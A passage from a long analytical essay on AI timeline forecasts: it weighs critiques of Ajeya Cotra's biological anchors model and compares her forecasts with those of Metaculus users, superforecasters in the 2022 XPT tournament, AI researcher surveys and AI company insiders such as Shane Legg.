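| Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
| FLOP per dollar doubles every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Model's FLOP per second, compared with the brain | 10 times as many | About a third as many |
| Weight of genome and evolution anchors together | 20% | 4% |
| Median date | About 2052 | About 2036 |

Hobbhahn's smaller model does less computation per second and needs fewer training examples, which lowers the compute requirement for each horizon anchor in Cotra's formula about 500-fold. He also assumed that algorithms would improve at close to the rate Hernandez and Brown had measured, while Cotra had assumed a slower rate. A more aggressive version of his forecast gave 2032, and by December 2023 his own median was 2030 or earlier.

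Hobbhahn thought the growth rates should be distributions that change over time, but his version also kept them as single values. He widened his personal forecast by hand instead.

A rough example suggests that using distributions instead of single values would have improved Cotra's forecast without changing it much. Suppose she had allowed a one-in-four chance that algorithms would become three times as efficient every year. In that case, effective compute in 2030 would be about 6,000 times what she expected, a level her model otherwise reached around 2041, when it gave TAI a probability of about 30%. Giving that case a quarter of the weight raises her probability for 2030 from 8% to 13 or 14%. Using single values made her overconfident, but choosing the wrong values hurt the forecast more.

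Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the elaborate model depended on one assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper at roughly the historical rate. If it does, any amount of computation eventually becomes affordable, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that the model was useful for getting from this assumption to a date.

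Nostalgebraist had a point that cheaper chips were crucial to the forecast, given Cotra's other inputs. If chips had stopped getting cheaper in 2025, the median requirement would not have been met until the late 2050s at the earliest, rather than 2047. But at the measured rate of algorithmic progress, with efficiency tripling every year, the same halt would delay the date by only about a year, from 2033 to 2034.

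Nostalgebraist also briefly warned readers to be even more wary of the algorithms forecast, quoting Cotra's admission that she had spent the least time on it. This warning turned out to matter more than the main argument. It shows that a careful reader, with Cotra's help, could find the weakest input before ChatGPT was released. But Nostalgebraist did not say that the predicted progress was too slow, so readers could not tell from the warning which way to adjust the forecast.

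### Blending the anchors

David Roodman, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, reviewed a draft in April 2020, before Cotra released the report. (The review became public in September 2022.) He questioned how she combined the anchors. She took a weighted average of their probability distributions:

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + …

Here x is the training requirement, each p is one anchor's distribution and each w is its weight. Roodman pointed out that all the anchors are supposed to estimate the same quantity. In Bayesian statistics, the way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions and rescale the result so that it adds up to 100%:

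p(x) ∝ p₁(x) × p₂(x) × …

Averaging the anchors' distributions can give a very different result from multiplying them. Suppose one anchor has a bell curve centred on 10^28 FLOP and another has an equally wide one centred on 10^41. Averaging keeps both humps, while multiplying produces a single hump near 3 × 10^34. That value is unlikely under both anchors, but any other value would be even less likely under at least one of them.

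Readers of the review objected that the anchors are rival hypotheses, not measurements. If a short horizon is enough, the long-horizon anchor is wrong, and multiplying the two distributions makes no sense. This objection seems right. Multiplication would also have made the forecast worse by giving early dates even less probability. If all six anchors had equally wide bell curves, their product would be centred on about 2 × 10^34 FLOP, very close to Cotra's median, but it would be less than half as wide as any one of them.

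Roodman wanted Cotra to ask how such different anchors could be reconciled, and he did not want anyone to apply the multiplication mechanically. He suggested a single model with two levels. The inner level is the training of one network, which corresponds to an animal growing up. The outer level is the researchers' search for a good design, which corresponds to evolution. Cotra had treated that search mainly as a multiple of the cost of the final training run. Roodman's focus on the search was sensible, since the final run has turned out to be a small part of what a company spends on computation.

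### Critics who thought the date too early

Barnett expected transformative AI later than Cotra did. He cited an estimate that the price of computation had halved only every three and a half years over the previous decade, and he doubted that engineers would suddenly find a way to make it fall faster again. He gave about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic, and he thought slower progress in hardware might also slow progress in algorithms.

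A commenter under *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. The chipmaker TSMC had opened a $17 billion factory in 2020. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world's entire yearly output by about 2080. Another commenter replied that each new factory also produces far more, so the cost per chip had stayed fairly steady.

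Barnett was wrong about the period up to 2025, when computation per dollar grew at least as fast as Cotra had forecast. One reply to him had anticipated this, suggesting that the price of computation for AI would fall faster than the price of computation in general, at least for some years, because of specialised chips, better networking and less precise arithmetic. The argument about factories concerns the decades after 2040 and is still open.

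The same reply pointed out that more uncertainty does not imply a later date, because widening Cotra's curve adds probability to the years before 2030 as well as to the distant future. Yudkowsky had made a related point through a character called Humbali, who urges anyone forecasting an early date to be humbler and move towards 2050. Yudkowsky answered that, by this logic, the humblest forecast would have a median 50,000 years away. But a forecaster with that median would be about 99% sure that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which is a very confident prediction.

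### Reasoning before answering

In February 2026, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the change of method Yudkowsky expected had not happened, and that progress had stayed smooth and measurable, much as Cotra had assumed. The one exception he mentioned since her forecast was a bend in the trend of time horizons around 2024, when developers began to let models reason at length before answering (test-time computation). A reply on the forum LessWrong argued that test-time computation was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had been talking about.

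A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every word it writes. If it has to answer immediately, a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one. To change this, developers give the model many problems whose answers a computer can check, let it write out long attempts, and adjust it to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model learns to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. It can then put more computation into a problem by writing more.

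This gives developers a way to improve performance without a larger training run. According to the Chinchilla result, a hundred times more training computation is best used to train a model about ten times as big on ten times as much data. The bigger model needs about ten times as much computation for each word, so the old model could write ten times as many words of reasoning with the same computation per answer. Where the extra reasoning helps as much as the extra size, the developer gets the same improvement as from a training run a hundred times larger, at a small part of its cost.

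The reply on LessWrong cited GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Each earlier numbered version of GPT had used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet AI was improving faster than before. The writer admitted that this felt like a smaller change than the transformer, the network design behind GPT, but argued that it had changed the relationship between training computation and ability that Cotra relied on.

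Alexander thought the effect too small to matter on a scale spanning many orders of magnitude. One commenter on the dispute agreed, describing it as two years of progress gained with little effort that developers could not easily repeat. A company pays for training once but pays for long reasoning every time someone uses the model, which can soon cost more than hiring a person. Falling prices weaken this objection. The commenter also thought the gains had come quickly because developers were starting from almost nothing.

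The error was much larger than two years. Correcting Cotra's growth rates moves the date when her median requirement becomes affordable from 2047 to 2031. Most of that shift comes from the correction to algorithmic progress. Epoch AI based its estimate of threefold yearly progress on language models that predate the reasoning models of 2024, so Cotra's date would have been far too late even without them.

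Yudkowsky said that "even a relatively small paradigm shift like that would obviate your calculations", provided that it cut costs by more than half every two years. Test-time computation probably meets that condition, but so does the ordinary algorithmic progress of the years before it. He also made the bolder claim that if AGI came as late as 2040, its builders would reach it by a method Cotra did not know how to use. Reasoning models are poor evidence for that claim because they are still large networks trained on text, and their method is close to the chaining of short reasoning steps that Cotra had described in 2020.

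## How Metaculus and superforecasters did over the same years

Most of Cotra's critics already spent a lot of time thinking about advanced AI. Other people forecast it over the same years as a competitive hobby or for a research project, and their record gives some idea of how hard it was to do better than she did. The best-documented groups are the users of Metaculus, a public website that collects and combines forecasts, and superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

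### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. The site scores users on their accuracy, weights their predictions and combines them into a community forecast. Two of its long-running questions are about when a "weakly general" AI system and the first general one will be announced.

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes some of the criteria. A weakly general system must do tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy. For example, it must solve the math section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from a picture and without explicit training, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single system must do all of this and be able to explain how it works. A general system must also withstand two hours of questioning by a person trying to expose it as a machine, show expertise in many fields, and control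 a robot well enough to assemble a car from instructions or a demonstration.

The weak question asks for much less than TAI, because a program could meet its criteria without adding anything to economic growth. The general question is closer. It demands a capable robot, which Cotra's virtual worker did not need, and a single system, where she would have accepted a collection of programs. But the site's users don't expect general AI to bring growth on her scale. Metaculus also asks how fast the world economy will be growing five years after AGI, and the median answer in 2026 was 7.4% a year, well short of 20–30%. (Only 35 people had answered.)

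In early 2020, the community's median for weakly general AI was 2050, at a time when perhaps 20 people had forecast. Cotra arrived at the same year a few months later for something much harder, so she was the more aggressive forecaster. The later medians look like this:

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI | Cotra's nearest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | About 2050, for TAI |
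| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | About 2040, for TAI |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 | About 2036, for AI that can do remote jobs |
| 2026, after mid-May | September 2027 | November 2030 | Early 2030s, for AI that beats experts at remote work |

Early in 2022, the Metaculus community expected general AI seven years later than Cotra expected TAI. Within a few months, its forecast moved about 17 years earlier. Hadshar quotes forecasters who attribute this change to a string of new models, including the language model LaMDA and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. This was the community's largest shift, and it came before ChatGPT. By the end of October, the community's median matched the year Cotra had chosen in August.

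GPT-4 brought the Metaculus date for general AI forward by another eight or nine years, to about five years before Cotra's date for a milestone that doesn't require a robot. The date has shifted by only about a year since then, but not steadily. FutureSearch found that the community became more cautious during 2025. The median date for weakly general AI, January 2026, passed without a system that met the criteria. Half of all median dates should pass before the predicted event happens, so this is only mild evidence that users overreacted to GPT-4.

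The site's forecasts aren't very consistent with each other. In 2026 its users expected superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI, or around January 2030, which is ten months before the median date for a general system. This is probably because the 357 people who answered the question about superintelligence differ from the 1,900 who answered the one about general AI, though users may instead think AI will surpass people at nearly everything before it can assemble a car.

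Agreement between Metaculus and Cotra is only weak evidence that either is right, because many Metaculus users share the AI risk community's views and read the same reports. In the forecasting tournament Hadshar describes, one team suggested deferring to Cotra, Kurzweil and the Metaculus community together, because all of them had spent a lot of time on the question. People who follow that advice will move towards Cotra's forecast, and their own forecasts will then look like independent support for hers. But Metaculus users are not uniformly alarmed about AI. They put the chance of human extinction within five years of AGI at 1%, although no one would be left to credit a higher forecast if extinction happened.

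### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to find out whether people with opposing views on threats to humanity could persuade each other. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. They worked in teams, argued in writing, and had incentives to be accurate and to write rationales that made other people more accurate. They made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

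For one question, superforecasters and experts predicted when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median expert 2046. On the same day, the Metaculus median for a similar system that could also operate a robot was 2040, 20 years earlier than the superforecasters' median.

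Even the best forecasters disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. Samotsvety defined AGI differently, as a system that passes a demanding adversarial Turing test, and its members had seen ChatGPT by then. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap.

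### The $35 million training run

Three of the tournament's questions overlapped with inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of them. Hadshar turned their median answers into growth rates:

| | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters (2022) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | About $400 million in early 2025 |
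| Spending doubles every | 2 to 2.5 years after 2025 | 8.4 years after 2024 | About 9 months |
| FLOP per dollar doubles every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.5 to 2.3 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 8 months |

The superforecasters' spending forecast soon proved too low. They predicted that the largest training run would cost $35 million in 2024, but in 2023 Epoch AI already estimated that the largest run had cost about $60 million. At a doubling every 8.4 years, $35 million in 2024 would grow to only about $300 million by 2050, less than GPT-4.5 probably cost in early 2025.

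Hadshar also collected the forecasters' reasons. Some thought that Meta and Google were cutting spending after years of easy money, or that companies had only been showing off and would start to spend more sensibly. Others inferred from the Chinchilla result that developers would run short of text, and one team concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla itself. GPT-4 took about eight times as much computation as PaLM. Several expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to make training cheaper. This assumed that companies wanted a fixed amount of computation, but they bought far more of it as it got cheaper.

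The superforecasters were aware of Cotra's argument. One team said that some of its members applied a modest multiplier to current costs, while others followed Cotra in expecting fast growth until spending reached the limits of company budgets or the share of GDP spent on past megaprojects. The team's median forecast was closer to the first group's view.

Part of the gap between the superforecasters' $35 million and Cotra's $1 billion arises because Hadshar had to compare a forecast for 2024 with one for 2025. Cotra expected spending to double every six months before 2025, so on her schedule the largest run of 2024 would have cost about $250 million, seven times the superforecasters' figure rather than 29 times. Cotra also allowed for secret runs, which she thought might be two to eight times as expensive as published ones. The tournament's question included secret runs too, but the superforecasters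 did not mention them in their rationales. Multiplying $35 million by eight gives $280 million, close to the $300 million in Cotra's conservative forecast for 2025.

The chip question was based on the retail price of a widely used processor at its release, whereas Cotra thought large companies paid a half to a third of the usual price. She had also counted improvements specific to AI, such as less precise arithmetic, that were irrelevant to the superforecasters' question. The superforecasters' starting figure of 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2024 was higher than the 4 × 10^17 that Cotra had projected for 2025 in her original report, but lower than the 3.8 × 10^18 in her 2022 correction.

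The superforecasters predicted algorithmic progress of about 1.5-fold a year, which was closer than Cotra's forecast to the measured rate but still far below it. Their question was about image recognition, and some of them extended Hernandez and Brown's trend. Cotra had assumed slower progress than that trend because she was forecasting something harder. If she had answered the tournament's question, she might well have given a number close to theirs.

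### Other people's numbers in Cotra's model

Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for R, the computation a transformative model would need, because nobody in the tournament forecast it. She replaced the growth rates and starting values with the superforecasters' medians. The probability that training would be affordable fell from 8% to 3% by 2030, from 46% to 20% by 2050, and from 78% to 60% by 2100. The median year moved to about 2090. It was about 2065 with the most aggressive inputs from the range around the superforecasters' medians, and after 2100 with the most conservative.

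Almost all of this delay comes from spending. Under the superforecasters' assumptions, the largest training run of 2050 would use about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Under Cotra's original assumptions, it would use about ten thousand times as much. The superforecasters' lower budgets account for a factor of about 1,400 of that difference, and their more expensive chips for a factor of about 7. If the compute used in the largest runs kept growing at its recent rate of 3.6-fold a year, it would pass the superforecasters' figure for 2050 in about 2029.

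Hadshar tried slowing their faster algorithmic progress, as Cotra had done with her own data, and the results changed surprisingly little. This is probably because Cotra limited total algorithmic progress. With a halving time of 1.6 years, algorithms would reach her hundredfold limit in about 11 years and her thousandfold limit in about 16, after which the rate of progress would no longer matter.

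The tournament's forecasts for spending and algorithms also give late dates in a model that doesn't use biology, so the biological anchors are not the cause. Hadshar put the forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, published in 2023, which estimates the training requirement from the measured relation between a language model's computation and its errors. The median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with those of the tournament's experts, and 2065 with those of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had expected budgets to grow by 6% to 11% a year, and Epoch AI had expected 34% to 91%. Actual growth up to 2025 was about 150% a year, which is above both ranges, though Epoch AI's range was meant to cover a longer period.

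### What they said when asked directly

After the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered a survey about AGI and TAI. Their median probabilities by 2070 were 13% for AGI and 3.75% for TAI, while the experts gave 25% and 16%. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. TAI required a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. That threshold is easier to meet than Cotra's, but the growth has to happen, which her conditional definition did not require.

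With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance that the computation will be affordable by 2070. Their direct forecast of TAI was about a tenth of that, so they evidently disagreed with more than her growth rates. Most of them must have thought that her distribution for R was too low, that computation alone would not be enough, or that AI would not make the economy grow by 15% a year even if it could do everyone's work. The second view is common in their rationales, where several teams doubted that larger models would lead to AGI without a further breakthrough. Someone who shares these doubts could correct every growth rate in Cotra's model and still not expect TAI this century.

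The direct answers deserve less weight than the tournament's forecasts, because nobody was rewarded for accuracy and the forecasters no longer discussed the questions. Some of the answers are also inconsistent. The superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, even though an event can't be less likely by a later date. About 26% put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet 38% agreed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2072. The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so many people must have tried ChatGPT before filling it in.

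### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on the result that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
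| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little AI progress, and the superforecasters expected much less than the experts. Across all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the climate questions help to explain why. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air collected 0.01 million tonnes, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in each case, which made them more accurate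 on hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate on AI.

The superforecasters' poor results on AI do not show that people who expected fast progress judge the long run better. The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on existential risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended existing trends. Cotra's forecast for 2025 largely extended trends in spending and chips, which may be much of why it did well.

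### AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers come closest to a mainstream view, and when Cotra wrote, their results were later than her forecast. The surveys usually cover high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which Cotra considered a harder target than TAI. The median date was 2061 in a 2016 survey, 2068 in a 2018 survey and 2060 in a 2019 survey. It was still around 2060 in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and fell to 2047 in 2023. The answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2023 the same researchers put the automation of all occupations in 2116, almost 70 years after machines that could do every task. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with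 a million-dollar prize for each. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

Some forecasters still give dates well after 2030. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey's definition of AGI is close to Cotra's virtual worker. The system has to outperform nine out of ten professionals at almost all the work in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the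 median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen, the experts' median is somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

The typical expert on this panel still gave a date close to Cotra's original one nearly six years after she published it and four years after she had abandoned it. The superforecasters had changed their estimates a lot, from a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 in the earlier survey to medians that now imply about 40% by 2047, though the newer figure is for a definition of AGI that leaves out physical work.

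The panel again underestimated short-range progress. When the survey opened on 20 April, METR's estimate was that the longest software tasks AI completed 80% of the time took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

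### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

The clearest case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was also well above average, but AI scored 53% a year before that date. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue to reach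 $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

Todd gives two reasons for these errors that probably apply to others. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often split the difference between it and the old one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If scores grow at a steady proportional rate, rising from 10% to 20% takes as long as rising from 2% to 4%, but it is easy to expect another two-point gain, to 12%.

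This is one participant's informal review of a handful of questions, and the results of another survey suggest otherwise. At the end of 2024, its respondents had a median forecast of 40% for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Most of their other median forecasts for benchmarks were also close. The survey was meant to track the outlook behind *AI 2027*, so it may have attracted people who followed AI closely, and its questions covered only one year ahead. Todd's verdict on "almost everyone" is too broad if it includes these respondents.

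Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Cotra defines TAI by its effect on economic growth, so this matters more for her forecast than a mathematics score does. A forecaster who was badly wrong about FrontierMath could still turn out to be right about TAI.

### Where Cotra's forecast was better

Cotra beat the superforecasters most clearly on the cost of the largest training run. If GPT-4.5 cost $400 million, her forecast was too high by a factor of 2.5 and theirs was too low by a factor of about 11, even though they had two more years of evidence. They were closer to each other in accuracy on the amount of computation. The superforecasters' budget and chip price imply a run of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, roughly the size of GPT-4, while hers imply 4 × 10^26 for 2025. GPT-4.5 used somewhat more than 10^26, so they were too low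 and she was too high, each by a factor of around four. Her advantage grows with every later year, because she expected budgets to rise by about a third each year and they expected a rise of less than a tenth.

It is too early to say whose forecast of the date of TAI was best. If TAI arrives in the 2030s, Cotra's forecast of 2050 will have been ten to twenty years closer than the surveys of AI researchers available to her, though part of that gap reflects the surveys' harder definition. She would also have done better than Metaculus users, who gave 2050 for a much easier milestone. That lead would have lasted only until the autumn of 2022, with Metaculus users ahead from 2023. But if the experts on the Institute's panel are right, 2050 was a good forecast and she was wrong to revise it.

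## What people inside AI companies expected

Superforecasters had to judge AI mostly from published results, while staff of AI companies saw some results earlier. One commenter on LessWrong wrote that people at OpenAI and DeepMind expected AGI roughly in the second half of the 2020s and had "totally called" the progress of the previous two years. The commenter quoted nobody, but remembered remarks by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the physicist Jared Kaplan, and an old blog post by Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder. Statements from before ChatGPT support the claim about Legg, but other insiders mostly gave later dates or none.

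### Legg's date

Legg started DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. On 31 December 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was "once again" leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged. His forecast was a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of later dates. It had its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war happened first. If the distribution starts at the end of 2011, it gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2021, 50% by 2027 and 90% by 2036.

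In a LessWrong interview the same year, which TIME also cites, Legg gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His median is nearly the same in both sources, but his 90% date is 14 years later in the interview, so he was probably less sure than his curve implies. He has since told TIME that he first made the prediction more than two decades earlier. He was speaking from memory, but the words "once again" show that he had chosen the date before the 2011 post.

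Legg also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. He meant a single system that had learned nearly all of its basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and that could solve simple problems that were new to it. By 2019 researchers had built rudimentary learned versions of each ability but had not combined them in one system. DeepMind's Gato came close about three years later, in 2022. It was a single network that could play video games, hold a conversation and control a robot arm.

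Legg's date for AGI has barely changed in fifteen years, although what he means by AGI may have. He now speaks of "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He gave it a 50% chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 above 50%, provisionally at 65%, according to the news site Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He expects full AGI, which could also produce new scientific theories or symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI. In 2011 he had called "human level" a rather vague term. His forecast is still on track if he meant minimal AGI then, but has slipped into the early 2030s if he meant full AGI.

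### Other dates from before ChatGPT

Alex Irpan, a researcher at Google, published the insider forecast most like Cotra's a month before she released her report. *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) defined AGI as AI that matches or beats people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. In 2015, Irpan had given a 10% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 50% chance by 2050, which put 40% of the probability within five years. The 2020 update moved both dates earlier and left the 90% date at 2070. Irpan warned readers not to expect an argument for the particular years.

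| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, DeepMind | December 2016 | General AI | At least a couple of decades away |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | November 2018 | Near-term AGI | A "serious possibility" |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | April 2019 | Computers as smart as people in every way | Perhaps tens of years, but unknown |
| OpenAI's staff | 2020 | AGI | Half thought it likely within 15 years |
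| Irpan, Google | August 2020 | AI that can do 95% of valuable work | 10% by 2035, 50% by 2045, 90% by 2070 |

Cotra gave TAI a 10% chance by about 2032, so over the next decade or so she expected faster progress than Irpan did.

Suleyman's remark appears in Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016), which mistakenly gives him Hassabis's job. A couple of decades from 2016 is 2036 at the earliest, at least eight years after Legg's date, so two DeepMind founders disagreed in public. Hassabis thought that AI beyond human control was still far away, according to TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers*, an undated report from some time after Google bought DeepMind.

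Synced (2018) reported a keynote speech in which Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, said OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that people should take near-term AGI seriously. Five months later he told the podcast Voices in AI (2019) that nobody knew when AGI would happen. The two statements are compatible, because even a 10% chance can be worth taking seriously, but nobody can score them as forecasts because neither gives a year or a probability.

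The best evidence about OpenAI as a whole is an annual employee vote on when AGI would arrive. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reports that half the lab thought AGI was likely within 15 years, which puts the median employee's date around 2035. Employees mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond. Their answers differed widely, so some may well have expected AGI in the 2020s, but the typical employee did not. The 2035 date is still 15 years earlier than both Cotra's median and the date Metaculus users gave in early 2020 for a much easier milestone.

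The commenter was right that insiders had expected the recent progress, but this does not count against Cotra. In an edit, the commenter added that people with 30-year forecasts, such as Cotra and Christiano, had also predicted it. People expecting AGI in 2028 and people expecting it in 2050 could both predict that language models would keep improving as companies spent more on training, but they disagreed about how soon this would lead to AGI. Later measurements of algorithmic progress are the best evidence on that question, and they favour the earlier dates.

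### Amodei's part in the report

Dario Amodei was helping shape Open Philanthropy's view of AI four years before Cotra finished her report. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) named Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as the technical advisers he had talked to most. He described them as close friends and warned that they were not a representative sample of researchers.

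The three advisers worked with three other early-career researchers on a list of "core open problems", types of reasoning that people can do but AI could not yet do. Karnofsky concluded from these discussions that the list was not clearly long, that many of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and that none clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's views pointed to at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Karnofsky gave the same estimate, and wrote that he could have gone much lower if the advisers had reached different conclusions.

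Cotra later set out, loosely, to test this claim, though she wrote that the project then broadened considerably. Amodei and Christiano, the advisers whose discussions with her led to the report, both worked at OpenAI in 2020. Her estimate of 15% by 2036 is consistent with Karnofsky's "at least 10%", but Amodei had helped to produce Karnofsky's figure and to start Cotra's project, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

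The overlap also makes it hard to argue that insiders were more far-sighted than outsiders. Christiano was an insider in 2020, and his dates were similar to Cotra's. Kokotajlo was an outsider when he argued in 2021 for a date near 2030, and he joined OpenAI the following year. Open Philanthropy gave money to OpenAI in 2017.

Some people close to the companies may have kept early dates for transformative AI to themselves. Someone who attended a private talk in 2018 later recalled that the hosts, two people whom Open Philanthropy treated more or less as senior advisers on AI, wanted to take early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get involved with but not that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory, and nobody can check it. But if such caution was common, insiders expected transformative AI sooner than public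 statements from those years suggest.

### Who joins and what people remember

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that this makes experts' predicted dates for AGI too early, apparently by decades. In *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, it compared public predictions by people working specifically on AGI with those of other AI researchers. The AGI researchers' dates were earlier by about five years among the most optimistic members of each group, and by sixty years or more among the least optimistic. OpenAI's executives seem to have taken this kind of selection for granted. When the company had about 500 employees, they wondered why a nonbeliever would want to work there.

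A staff vote therefore reflects who joined as well as what they learned afterwards. Legg, who made the most successful insider forecast on record, is the clearest case. He says he arrived at his date before DeepMind existed, so he cannot have based it on DeepMind's results and may have used no inside information.

Early forecasts are also more likely to be recorded. AI Impacts (2015) imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will have no reason to. Anyone who collects forecasts from these books will find five, with a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten writers is 2050.

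Later recollections make the record look even tidier. About fifteen years after DeepMind's founding, a Wired interviewer remembered the company's plan as "like a 20-year mission", which would end in 2030. Hassabis agreed that it was "pretty much dead on track". A moment later he put the chance of AGI in the next five to ten years at maybe 50%, a window that runs to 2035. In 2026, he recalled DeepMind's 2010 pitch to investors as two steps without dates, first solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else (McDowell 2026).

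Companies also have a financial reason to favour early dates, because a company that attracts investors with the prospect of AGI can't easily tell them to expect it in 2050. OpenAI had no business model before it released ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, according to AI Now Institute (2024), and it kept pointing investors and partners to its pursuit of AGI. When an audience laughed at this plan, Altman replied that he believed it would happen. He may well have been sincere, since people can believe claims that they profit from making.

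This incentive has changed over time. When Hassabis and Suleyman gave their distant dates, DeepMind belonged to Google and had little need to attract investors. Newspapers were asking whether AI was dangerous, and a distant date was reassuring. Both pressures probably affected the OpenAI vote least, because employees were answering one another.

### What insiders could see

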